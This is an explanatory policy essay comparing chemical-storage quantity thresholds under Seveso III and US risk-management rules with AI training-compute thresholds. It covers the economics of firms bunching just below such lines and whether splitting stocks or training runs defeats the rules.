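# Operating just below regulatory thresholds in chemical storage and AI training

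## What are quantity thresholds, and what changes when one is crossed?

A quantity threshold is an amount of something at which a law starts to impose extra duties. In chemical safety, the amount is the weight of a dangerous substance. A workshop with two cylinders of ammonia and a factory with 300 tonnes of it handle the same poison, but an accident at the factory could harm people far beyond the site. Major-hazard law is meant to cover the factory without burdening the workshop with paperwork. Since 2023, several governments have also set thresholds for artificial intelligence, based on training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The extra duties fall on the developers of the largest models.

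A warehouse may hold 49 tonnes of a substance with a 50-tonne threshold, and a developer may end a training run slightly below the threshold set by statute. Either may want to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold, or may have a reason unrelated to the law. To tell these cases apart, one first has to know where the thresholds are and what they trigger.

### Seveso's two tiers

*Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) is the European Union's main law on major chemical accidents. It is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town contaminated by dioxin from a nearby chemical plant in 1976. The Directive applies its quantity thresholds to each establishment, meaning the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. Tonnage is therefore counted across the whole site, whatever the size of the individual tanks.

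Most substances on the Directive's list have two qualifying quantities. A site that reaches the first is in the lower tier, and one that reaches the second is in the upper tier. The European Union set these quantities at 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia (ammonia without water, used in refrigeration and to make fertiliser). More dangerous substances generally have lower thresholds. Those for chlorine are 10 and 25 tonnes, and those for the poison gas phosgene are 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes, while those for petrol and other petroleum products are 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes. Ammonium nitrate has four different pairs, depending on its grade. A site's tier depends on the maximum quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time, so a store that is full for only two weeks each spring is treated as full.

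At the lower tier, the operator must notify the authorities of the substances on the site, their quantities and physical form, the activity there, and anything in the surroundings that could cause an accident or make one worse. The operator must also write a major-accident prevention policy, put it into practice and review it at least every five years. Basic information about the site must always be available to the public. Inspectors visit at least once every three years, unless the authority has set its own schedule after a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

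The upper tier adds much heavier duties. The operator must produce a safety report showing that it has identified the possible accident scenarios and taken the measures needed to prevent them. If those measures are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit the site from operating. The operator also draws up an emergency plan for the site and gives public authorities the information they need to prepare one for the area outside it. People who live within reach of an accident must receive safety instructions at least every five years without having to ask, and the default interval between inspections drops to one year.

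A site with 49 tonnes of ammonia and no other listed substance has none of these duties under the Directive, not even notification. Reaching 50 tonnes therefore changes what the authorities know about the site as well as what the operator must do.

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), 11,059 establishments fell under the Directive in 2022, about 57% of them in the lower tier and 43% in the upper. That year, 21% of the external emergency plans had not been tested within the Directive's three-year limit, which most countries blamed on the pandemic.

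### The American programmes and the 10,000-pound line

The United States has two federal programmes where the EU has one directive. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program, which chiefly concerns people and places outside the plant. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs Process Safety Management, which protects workers inside it. Both programmes apply their thresholds to each process, which can be smaller than a site. A process is any activity involving the substance, and it can include several vessels that are connected by pipes or close together.

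OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* and EPA's table in the Code of Federal Regulations both set the threshold for anhydrous ammonia at 10,000 pounds. That is about 4.5 tonnes, or 2,144 gallons by the conversion in the North Dakota Department of Agriculture's *Risk Management Program*. The EU's lower-tier threshold under Seveso is roughly eleven times higher. Both American programmes would therefore cover a cold store with 20 tonnes of ammonia in its refrigeration system, but Seveso would not. Farmers who hold ammonia as fertiliser are exempt from EPA's programme.

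Once a process holds more than the threshold, the facility must prepare a hazard assessment, a prevention programme and an emergency programme, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112(r)* (2020). The hazard assessment covers a worst-case release, other accident scenarios and the accidents of the past five years. The prevention programme covers maintenance, monitoring and training, and the emergency programme covers medical care and warnings to the public and the fire service. The facility must send EPA a plan summarising all three, then revise and resubmit it every five years. EPA had plans from about 12,000 facilities at the end of 2019. The requirements vary with the risk. They are lightest in Program 1, which is for processes whose worst release would reach no member of the public and which have had no accident with specified off-site effects in five years. Other processes fall into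 Program 2 or the more demanding Program 3, which uses OSHA's standard as its prevention programme.

OSHA's standard in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires a team that includes someone with experience of the particular process to analyse its hazards and repeat the analysis at least every five years. The employer must also write operating procedures and certify them annually, train workers, inspect and test the equipment, review the safety of any significant change before making it, and investigate near misses as well as accidents.

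OSHA's standard applies "at or above" the threshold quantity and EPA's only to "more than" that amount, so OSHA's covers a process with exactly 10,000 pounds of ammonia and EPA's does not. In practice, fluctuating stocks matter more than this difference. EPA's *What if the quantity in the process fluctuates?* states that operators must comply immediately once they exceed the threshold, and that filing early may be prudent. In a letter about a warehouse full of aerosol cans, OSHA (2019) took the firmer position that short dips below the threshold do not end coverage if the employer has no controls to keep the stock below it.

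Some oversight continues below the threshold. According to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule Overview*, a general duty clause also covers the listed substances and makes facilities responsible for managing them safely. The programme may become less demanding, as EPA proposed revisions in February 2026 to reduce the burden on facilities. Comments closed on 11 May, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*.

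### How to count training compute

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model processes data. Developers measure text data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is an amount, like the distance a car has travelled, not a rate like a chip's speed in operations per second.

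A short formula gives a good estimate for the main phase of training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the European threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

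Many large models now use only some of their parameters to process each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, the formula counts only the parameters used per token, called active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters in total but 50 billion active, trained on 20 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full trillion by mistake would give a figure twenty times too high and place the model above every threshold now in use.

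Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic roughly estimated around the same time that a 10^25-operation run would cost $7–10 million and a 10^26-operation run ten times as much.

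Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and a developer can estimate it before training begins. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk. The comparison with chemicals is loose here, because the ammonia in a tank is the very thing that could escape, whereas the computing operations used in training are harmless in themselves and only roughly indicate what the finished model can do. A chemical operator can also get back below a threshold by reducing its stock, but a model's training compute can only increase.

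### The AI lines in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*), and it now matters only because later laws copied its 10^26 figure.

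The EU's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can serve many different tasks, poses "systemic risk", and this presumption triggers the duties. California followed in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Like Seveso, the California law has two tiers, but its second tier is based on revenue. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that some duties apply only where the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

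| Law | Line | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model and its hardware secure | In force |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents; respect protections for whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
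| California SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | All of the above; write, publish and follow a safety framework; publish assessments of catastrophic risk | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
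| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further criteria on the system's technology and impact | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; maintain a system for handling safety incidents; submit the results to the science ministry | In force since 22 January 2026 |

The AI duties resemble the upper-tier Seveso ones: notifying the authority, studying what could go wrong, documenting precautions and reporting accidents. California mostly requires disclosure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers there publish their reports on their own websites, while the comparable European disclosures go to regulators.

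Laws differ in what they count toward a threshold. The EU counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) as well as the main training run. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* interprets SB 53 as counting fine-tuning too.

The thresholds can also change. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as technology changes, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and may recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since July 2026, did not change the 10^25 figure. The amendment's best-known change postpones the duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and the Act defines those systems by their use, not by training compute.

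### Staying below, splitting and avoidance

Staying below a threshold means holding or using slightly less than the threshold amount, for whatever reason. A cold store whose refrigeration system contains 9,500 pounds of ammonia stays below the American threshold, even if the engineer who sized the system didn't know the threshold existed.

Splitting means dividing one stock or one training effort into parts that each fall below the threshold. For example, an operator who needs 16,000 pounds of ammonia might keep it in two tanks of 8,000 pounds each. The legal effect depends on the rules for adding the parts together. Under the US definition of a process, two tanks close to each other may still count as a single process.

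Avoidance means staying below a threshold, or splitting a quantity, in order to escape the duties that apply above the threshold, whether or not the law allows it. A developer that planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cut it to 9.9 × 10^24 so that it wouldn't have to notify the Commission would be avoiding the threshold. A developer that stopped at the same figure because it ran out of money would not, although a table of training compute would show the same figure for both models.

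Regulators sometimes encourage deliberate reductions. An appendix to OSHA's standard suggests that employers, including small ones, order smaller shipments and keep their stocks below the threshold quantities. Where that is not feasible, it suggests dispersing the stock around the site so that a release in one place cannot cause a release in another. Following this advice reduces both the employer's paperwork and the amount of ammonia that could escape from any one place.

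## Why would anyone stop just short of a threshold, and does it defeat the rule?

Economists call a point where a tax or other burden jumps a notch. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes notches from kinks, where only the rate of increase changes. Many income taxes have kinks. Someone who earns a pound more than a bracket's limit pays the higher rate on that pound alone, whereas at a notch the extra pound would make the total bill jump. Safety thresholds are notches because the tonne that takes a site to its qualifying quantity triggers notification, a written prevention policy and inspections, while the next tonne adds almost no further burden.

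### The arithmetic of stopping short

Write π(q) for the yearly profit an operator makes from holding a stock of q tonnes, before any cost of compliance. Profit is highest at some preferred quantity, q*. Call the threshold T and the yearly cost of the duties above it F. An operator whose q* lies below T can ignore the threshold. One whose q* lies above T can hold q* and earn π(q*) − F, or cut the stock to T and earn π(T). Stopping short pays when

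π(q*) − π(T) < F

that is, when the smaller stock costs less in lost profit than the duties would cost.

A warehouse storing high-grade ammonium nitrate fertiliser reaches Seveso's lower-tier threshold at 1,250 tonnes. This fertiliser gets more than 28% nitrogen from ammonium nitrate and can detonate under some conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs €20,000 a year and that holding d tonnes less than the preferred stock costs ½d² euros a year. The cost rises with the square of d because a merchant gives up the least useful tonnes first. The first tonne given up costs 50 cents, and the hundredth costs about €100.

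| Preferred stock | Profit lost by holding 1,250 tonnes | Cost of compliance | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 tonnes | €1,250 | €20,000 | Stop short |
| 1,400 tonnes | €11,250 | €20,000 | Stop short |
| 1,450 tonnes | €20,000 | €20,000 | Either |
| 1,600 tonnes | €61,250 | €20,000 | Comply |
| 2,500 tonnes | €781,250 | €20,000 | Comply |

(Seveso applies at 1,250 tonnes exactly, so a real operator would stop at 1,249. The example ignores the odd tonne.)

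Only operators who would like to hold between 1,250 and 1,450 tonnes change how much they store. A merchant who wants 2,500 tonnes would have to give up half the business to save €20,000. Raising the cost of compliance widens the range slowly. Quadrupling it to €80,000 would only double the width of the range, raising its upper end to 1,650 tonnes. Even duties costing €200 a year would lead operators who want to hold up to 20 tonnes more than the threshold to stay just below it.

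Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, finds the same pattern in a general model of firms that differ in efficiency. The most efficient firms produce well above the exempt quantity and accept regulation. Moderately efficient firms cluster exactly at the exempt quantity, and the least efficient would have produced less than that anyway.

A merchant could also stay below the threshold by splitting the stock between sites. Suppose a second warehouse in another town rents for €15,000 a year. A merchant who wants 2,000 tonnes would never cut the stock to 1,250, because that would lose €281,250, but keeping 1,000 tonnes in each warehouse would save €5,000 compared with complying. Whether splitting is worthwhile depends more on the number of extra sites needed than on how far the stock exceeds the threshold. A merchant with 4,000 tonnes would need three more warehouses, at €45,000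 a year, and would do better to comply.

Over time, a threshold can also reduce the number of firms far above it. In *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) studied a Finnish rule, in force from 1973 to 2009, under which firms paid a higher payroll tax once their yearly capital depreciation passed €50,500. They estimate that the rule left about 18% fewer firms above the threshold than there would have been without it, and that the shortfall extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold. A firm that holds back this year starts the next year smaller, and some firms that would have become large never do. The warehouse table covers only one year's decision, so it understates how a permanent threshold affects a growing business.

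### How economists look for it

If every merchant followed the table, no warehouse would hold between 1,250 and 1,450 tonnes, and many would cluster just below the 1,250-tonne threshold. Economists call this clustering "bunching". To measure it, they need to know how many warehouses would have held that amount without the threshold, which nobody can observe.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, developed the usual way of estimating this, using about a million Pakistani income tax returns a year. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate, which rose at each bracket limit, so every limit was a notch. They counted the taxpayers in narrow income bands and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands close to a notch, where people might have reacted to it. They then extended the curve across the omitted bands to estimate the distribution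 without a notch. The excess is how many more people there are just below the notch than the curve predicts, and the gap is how many fewer there are just above it.

The two can be turned into a measure of how far people moved:

excess ≈ (number expected per tonne at the line) × (width of the range that moved)

Suppose the curve for the fertiliser warehouses predicts 10 warehouses in every 50-tonne band. The four bands between 1,250 and 1,450 tonnes are empty, and the band just below the line holds 50 warehouses, an excess of 40. Dividing that excess by the expected density of 0.2 warehouses per tonne gives 200 tonnes, the figure in the table.

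Kleven and Waseem found a clear excess of taxpayers below the notches, and a larger one where the tax rate jumped further. Each notch has a range just above it where a person could work less and still keep more money, yet 50% to 80% of the self-employed people in those ranges stayed there, as did about 90% of the wage earners. Kleven and Waseem attributed much of this to people misunderstanding the tax or not knowing about it. The lack of a cluster below a threshold is therefore weak evidence that nobody has a reason to stop short.

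Plants also bunch below thresholds in environmental rules. In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) list the Seveso directives among many size-based rules and examine the American Clean Air Act, which puts heavier duties on plants that could emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year. Their preliminary results show plants bunched below 100 tons, and in their model the smallest plant that accepts the heavier duties is at about 124 tons. Plants above the threshold also face more enforcement, so staying below it avoids extra attention from inspectors as well as spending on equipment.

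### What a pile below the line leaves open

The smooth curve is a guess at how the data near the threshold would look if the threshold had not disturbed them. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) shows formally that even perfect knowledge of the observed distribution does not reveal the shape of the undisturbed one inside the affected range. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that without assumptions about that shape, the amount of bunching does not reveal how responsive people are. Small numbers make the problem worse. A country may have only a few dozen large fertiliser stores, and few AI models are near any compute threshold. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) deals with cases where bunching is rare or the undisturbed distribution is uncertain.

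Thresholds also tend to be round numbers, which people favor even where there is no threshold. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in whole thousands. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring how many people reported similar round numbers where the tax did not change. Anyone studying chemical stocks has the same problem, because manufacturers sell tanks in round sizes.

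Some firms cross a threshold but report that they are below it. French firms take on extra duties at 50 employees, and tax records show a peak in the number of firms with 49. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, used the distorted distribution of firm sizes to estimate that the duties cost roughly one employee's yearly salary, paid once, plus a payroll tax of 0.04%. But employers report the headcount in the tax records themselves. When Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt each firm's size from social security records of individual workers, the peak disappeared. Many of the firms had kept growing and reported a smaller number, with little risk of punishment. A peak caused by false reports is weak evidence of what firms would pay to stay small, and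 it calls for a different remedy, which is to check the reported numbers.

Even with honest data and a good curve, the count can't show why merchants stopped just below the line. In the warehouse example, 50 merchants are just below it and 10 of them would have been there anyway, but the count doesn't show which 10. Of the other 40, some may have wanted to escape the duties and some may have followed official advice to hold less, and the count would be the same either way.

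### When a smaller stock serves the rule

Holding less of a dangerous substance is a recognised safety method. EPA lets facilities count their own limits on how full a vessel may be when they calculate their worst-case release. According to its *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*, the agency wanted to acknowledge operators who make a process safer by deliberately keeping less in it, for example by running vessels half full to leave room for upsets.

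Kaplow gives an economic case for welcoming firms that stop just short of a threshold. Every tonne stored puts neighbours at some risk, even at a site that obeys every rule, and the operator doesn't pay for that risk, so unregulated operators store too much. A threshold that makes them store less does some good before any inspection. Kaplow shows that a rule can be better than no rule even if no firm ends up regulated, because firms cut back to stay exempt. In some conditions, fewer firms cut back than would be best.

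However, an exempt tonne is usually more dangerous than a regulated one. Kaplow's test multiplies quantity by harm per tonne to compare the total harm from the larger regulated stock with that from the smaller exempt one. The merchant who drops from 1,400 tonnes to 1,250 cuts the stock by 11%, so the neighbours are worse off if the duties would have reduced the expected harm per tonne by more than 11%. For the merchant at 1,450 tonnes, the break-even is 14%. Operators who stop short would otherwise be only slightly above the threshold, so they give up little stock and avoid all the duties.

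Neighbours gain even less from a smaller stock when the hazard is an explosion. A standard rule of thumb in blast engineering is that the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the mass. Cutting 1,400 tonnes to 1,250 shortens that distance by less than 4%. Neighbours are worse off when a site stops just short of the threshold in this way, unless the duties it avoids achieve almost nothing or a backstop such as the American general duty clause provides much of the same protection.

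The operator's savings count as well. The merchant who wanted 1,300 tonnes gives up €1,250 of profit to avoid €20,000 of compliance costs, and the €18,750 difference is a gain to society. For a merchant who wanted 1,450 tonnes, the lost profit equals the compliance saving, so only the change in harm remains. A regulator might raise the threshold if the duties seem to cost more than they are worth for sites of this size. That would also lead some larger merchants to cut their storage to escape the duties, and Kaplow finds that the net effect on society can be good or bad.

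Kaplow adds that small firms often cannot pay for the damage they cause, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them less. He also cites work by Becker and Henderson suggesting that American production shifted to new small plants that inspectors rarely visited, and that air quality worsened.

A company can also stay below a threshold by dividing its stock between sites. SAFTENG's *Is “dispersal of inventory” an accepted method to maintain inventories BELOW PSM/RMP* answers yes and cites OSHA's 1994 compliance directive, which covers when separated lots still form a single process. Suppose a merchant moves 1,400 tonnes into two distant warehouses of 700 tonnes each. By the cube-root rule, the damage from an explosion at either one reaches about 79% as far as before and covers about 63% of the area. The worst single accident is much smaller, but the two danger areas together cover about 26% more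 ground than the old one, and a fire can now start in two places. If the warehouses are close enough for a fire in one to set off the other, the merchant has lost the safety measures that the duties required without any gain in safety.

### Dividing a training effort

Chemicals split between two warehouses of 700 tonnes each stay in separate places, but a developer that divides AI training can combine the products into one model that is no less capable than its parts.

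Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *FlexOlmo*. They trained a base model on 1 trillion tokens of public text, then made specialists by training copies of it separately, each on 50 billion tokens of one kind of material, such as mathematics or code. They kept the base's parameters fixed during this second stage so that the specialists would stay compatible. They then joined the parts in a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router chooses which parts handle each token. In a test with the base and three specialists, the joined model averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, while the best specialist alone scored 42.5. A model trained jointly in the ordinary way scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

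Commercial developers now do something similar late in training. The Korean company Upstage trained twelve specialists for its Solar Open 2 model and then combined them into one model, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). It used multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the final model attempts a task and a specialist corrects it token by token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with two specialists, one for reasoning and acting on tasks and one for helpfulness and safety. Upstage had little reason to think about thresholds, because its main training run comes to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula for training compute, roughly a ninth of the European threshold.

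Developers can also divide the main run across separate groups of chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google DeepMind team had each group train its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. A central program repeatedly collected the changes, combined them and sent the result back. The model performed about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the method outperformed ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the communication. The groups contribute to a single model throughout, so its training compute is the sum of all their work, however small each group's share.

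These results can be used to argue that splitting defeats an AI threshold. The threshold exists because compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes. If the law counted each part separately, the finished model would have the abilities the threshold was meant to catch without triggering any of the duties. Dividing a chemical stock at least makes the worst possible accident smaller, but splitting a training run has no comparable benefit once the parts are recombined into one model.

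Recombining has limits, however. FlexOlmo's specialists all needed the same base model, trained on a trillion tokens, and each added only 5% to that total. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) likewise attributes the compatibility of its five specialists to their common base model. A developer can divide the later training in this way, but not the base training, which is the largest single piece. Recombining can also reduce quality. In a small-scale test, *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) found that neither merging specialists nor pooling their predictions matched one model trained on all the data. It suggests that when specialists are averaged, the others easily override a skill that only one of them has.

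*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that a threshold set slightly above current models would be hard for developers of the next generation to evade. A new generation has usually needed about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would have to split training into about ten parts and recombine them to stay under the threshold. This protection weakens as ordinary models grow past the threshold, because more developers then plan runs that a small cut in compute would bring below it.

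## Do chemical facilities keep their stocks just below the line?

Some do, and at least one has said so in an official filing. A French warehouse operator applied to store up to 495 tonnes of aerosols and up to 95 tonnes of goods in another hazard class, and promised that the site would stay under Seveso's lower tier. At most other sites, outsiders see only a low figure and have to guess whether the operator had the law in mind.

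The two caps, however, seem to fall below different thresholds from the one the operator named. France has its own list of hazardous installations, the Direction générale de la prévention des risques' *Nomenclature des installations classées* (2026), and some of its duties begin at smaller quantities than Seveso's. According to Ineris (2025), the French institute for industrial risks, an operator must file a declaration once it could have 20 tonnes of substances that are very toxic to aquatic life on the site. Seveso's lower tier for these substances begins at 100 tonnes.

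The warehouse's caps appear to belong to two neighbouring entries on the list. One covers the less flammable kind of aerosol, which requires a declaration at 500 tonnes and enters Seveso's lower tier at 5,000. The other covers goods one grade less toxic to aquatic life, which require a declaration at 100 tonnes and enter the lower tier at 200. If so, each cap is 5 tonnes below the French declaration threshold and well below Seveso's lower tier.

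The filing is therefore good evidence of staying below a threshold, but the duties avoided are lighter than it first suggests. At 500 tonnes of aerosols, the operator would have to file a declaration and follow some standard technical rules. It would not yet need the prevention policy or face the regular inspections that come with Seveso. The promise about the lower tier may also have been meant for the site's neighbours, since a site outside Seveso is easier to explain to them. Because 5 tonnes is less than a full lorryload, the operator has to track its stock daily if it wants to fill the warehouse up to the caps.

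American trade advice treats the practice as ordinary compliance work. An article in EHS Daily Advisor, a publication for environmental and safety managers, lists ways for sites close to a threshold in EPA's Risk Management Program to get below it. A manager can redesign the process to use less of the substance, fit a smaller tank, or move a tank to where a release from another process would no longer affect it. The first two options reduce the amount on the site, while moving a tank only disperses it, an approach OSHA's appendix also suggests.

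Where these options cost too much, the article suggests asking the state to write a limit into the site's operating permit. The operator also has to keep records that could prove it stayed below the limit, such as a logbook of the volume in the tank or receipts for every delivery. Advice like this suggests that managers ask how to stay below the threshold, but it doesn't show how many have done so.

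### Leaving the register

A low figure can be hard to interpret even when the dates and quantities are known, as one American case shows. In September 1999 a company told EPA that the refrigeration system at its fruit-processing plant and cold store, about half a mile from a college campus, used 18,088 pounds of ammonia. This was well over the 10,000-pound threshold, and the plant entered the Risk Management Program at its most demanding level. In December 2006 the company wrote that the actual amount in the system was less than 8,000 pounds and asked to leave the programme. EPA agreed, effective from the letter's postmark date.

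In March 2011 the company registered the same system again, with 16,500 pounds. By February 2016 it had expanded the system to hold up to 21,610 pounds. SAFTENG's *EPA RMP Citations @ fruit processing plant and controlled temperature storage warehouse* reports this history and puts the cost of the citations at about $53,000.

The company may have removed more than half of its ammonia and later put it back, miscounted in 1999 or 2006, or given EPA a figure it knew to be wrong. The word "actual" in the 2006 letter suggests a corrected estimate more than a removal of ammonia. A correction of that size is possible because the ammonia in a closed refrigeration system is spread through vessels and pipes, so the total can't be read off a gauge. But the later figure of 16,500 pounds is much closer to the first estimate than to the second. If the system held about that much all along, the plant spent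 more than four years outside the programme with well over the threshold quantity of ammonia. These figures don't show intent, so the case is weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance than the French filing, where the operator stated its aim.

An honest operator must also leave the programme after a real reduction. EPA's *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity* says that if a site's only covered process no longer exceeds the threshold because production or storage has fallen, the site must deregister within six months. A site with other covered processes must submit a revised plan instead. A national count of deregistrations would therefore be hard to use as a measure of avoidance, because it would count a cold store that cut its ammonia to escape the paperwork the same as one that lost customers or one that recalculated its inventory and got a lower number.

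The register can also miss sites that are over the threshold. EPA (2008) reports that in February 2008 its inspectors found more ammonia at the Dovex Fruit Company in Wenatchee, Washington, than a site may hold without a federal risk plan. Dovex agreed to pay $98,241 to settle the alleged violations. The register omits both a plant that holds 12,000 pounds and fails to file and a plant that holds 9,500 pounds and does not have to file, so telling them apart would take an inspection or some other record of the ammonia.

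Bunching is hard to detect in a register that starts at the threshold, because the register has no sites below it. A researcher could still look for a shortage of sites just above 10,000 pounds, but could not see an excess just below. Seveso's upper-tier threshold is more promising, because sites just below it are in the lower tier and have already reported their quantities. France's declarations could provide quantities for part of the range below the lower tier.

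Two statistical studies of similar rules, one on toxic chemicals in factories and the other on hog farms, had better data. They can show how businesses respond to a quantity threshold, but neither covers the stocks at Seveso or Risk Management Program sites. They therefore don't test whether those stocks bunch just below the thresholds, or give a rate that one could apply to them.

### Why Massachusetts factories stopped reporting

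*What do we really know* (Bennear 2008) studied the reports that factories in Massachusetts file on toxic chemicals. Under the federal Toxics Release Inventory, factories with at least ten employees must publish how much of each listed chemical they release in a year if they handle more than a threshold amount of it. The threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical that a factory makes or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one that it uses in some other way. Massachusetts is stricter, and requires a factory that passes a federal threshold for one chemical to report every listed chemical of which it handles more than 10,000 pounds a year.

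The state also collects two things that the federal programme doesn't. One is how much of the chemical a factory used, which it must report along with how much it released. The other, which is optional, is the reason a factory didn't report a chemical it had reported the year before.

A draft of the study, under the name Lori Snyder, appears in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004) and includes the answers in detail. Factories stopped reporting a chemical in 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999, and gave a reason in 1,271 of them.

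| Reason for no longer reporting the chemical | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in use, but below the threshold | 844 | 66% |
| Not used this year | 96 | 8% |
| Replaced by a different chemical | 87 | 7% |
| Use ended without a substitute | 60 | 5% |
| Decline in business | 31 | 2% |
| Other, most often because the state had taken the chemical off its list | 153 | 12% |

For the cases without an answer, Bennear estimated the likely reason from the factory's industry, the year, its releases and how far its use had been above 10,000 pounds. In a typical case, there was a 60% chance that the factory had dropped below the threshold while still using the chemical. Starting 10% closer to the threshold raised that chance by 6.5 percentage points. Bennear estimated that in 72% of the cases without an answer, the factory had also dropped below the threshold while still using the chemical.

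These are large shares, but the answer on the form shows only that a factory fell below the threshold, not why. A factory that used 10,500 pounds last year will fall below it if its use drops by 5%, whether or not the manager has considered the threshold. If the cause was a small drop in orders, the manager could truthfully have ticked either "decline in business" or "below the threshold". The finding about distance has the same weakness. Managers who aim to get below the threshold would mostly be the ones already close to it, but ordinary fluctuations would also take the closest factories below it first. In 379 of the 3,758 cases, the factory later started reporting the chemical again, which looks more like fluctuation than a settled policy of staying below the threshold.

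Massachusetts partly wanted this to happen. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act encourages factories to use less of these chemicals, and the state runs an active programme to help prevent pollution. Some of the 844 cases must be factories that did what the law encourages, but we can't tell them apart on the form from factories that trimmed their use to keep their releases out of the newspapers.

Bennear's main concern was how missing reports affect the official figures. When a factory stops reporting a chemical, people who add up the data count its releases as zero, although it may be releasing nearly as much as before. She recalculated the fall in releases under three assumptions about factories that had gone below the threshold.

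| Assumed releases after a factory drops below the threshold | Fall in releases on the site, 1990–1999 | Fall in all releases, including waste sent elsewhere, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the official totals | 76% | 54% |
| Shrinking at about the average rate for reporting factories | 68% | 36% |
| The last reported amount, every year from then on | 43% | 31% |

Bennear concludes that up to 40% of the reported decline may come from factories dropping out of the data, a worst-case figure based on the last row. Under the middle assumption, the missing reports account for about a tenth of the decline in on-site releases and about a third of the decline in all releases. The worst case falls to between 15% and 17% if we count only the factories that gave "below the threshold" as their reason and leave out the estimates for factories that gave no reason.

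Even so, the worst case is possible. In 287 cases, a factory fell below the threshold, stopped reporting and later started again. On average, its releases were 796 pounds higher when it returned than in its last report before the gap. Factories that came back may not resemble those that stayed below the threshold, but they show that a factory can fall below a limit on chemical use without a lasting cut in its releases.

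The missing reports also distort comparisons between factories. Bennear ranked the factories by their releases, divided them into four equal groups, and found that up to 45% could be in the wrong group. Errors were most common among the factories that seemed cleanest. In the draft, adding the missing releases would have moved up to 66% of the factories in the best group to a worse one, compared with 24% of those in the worst group moving to a better one. A safety regulator could similarly overestimate the gain in safety if the number of registered ammonia sites fell by a tenth. Some of the missing sites might only have cut their stocks from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, which would barely change the danger to their neighbours.

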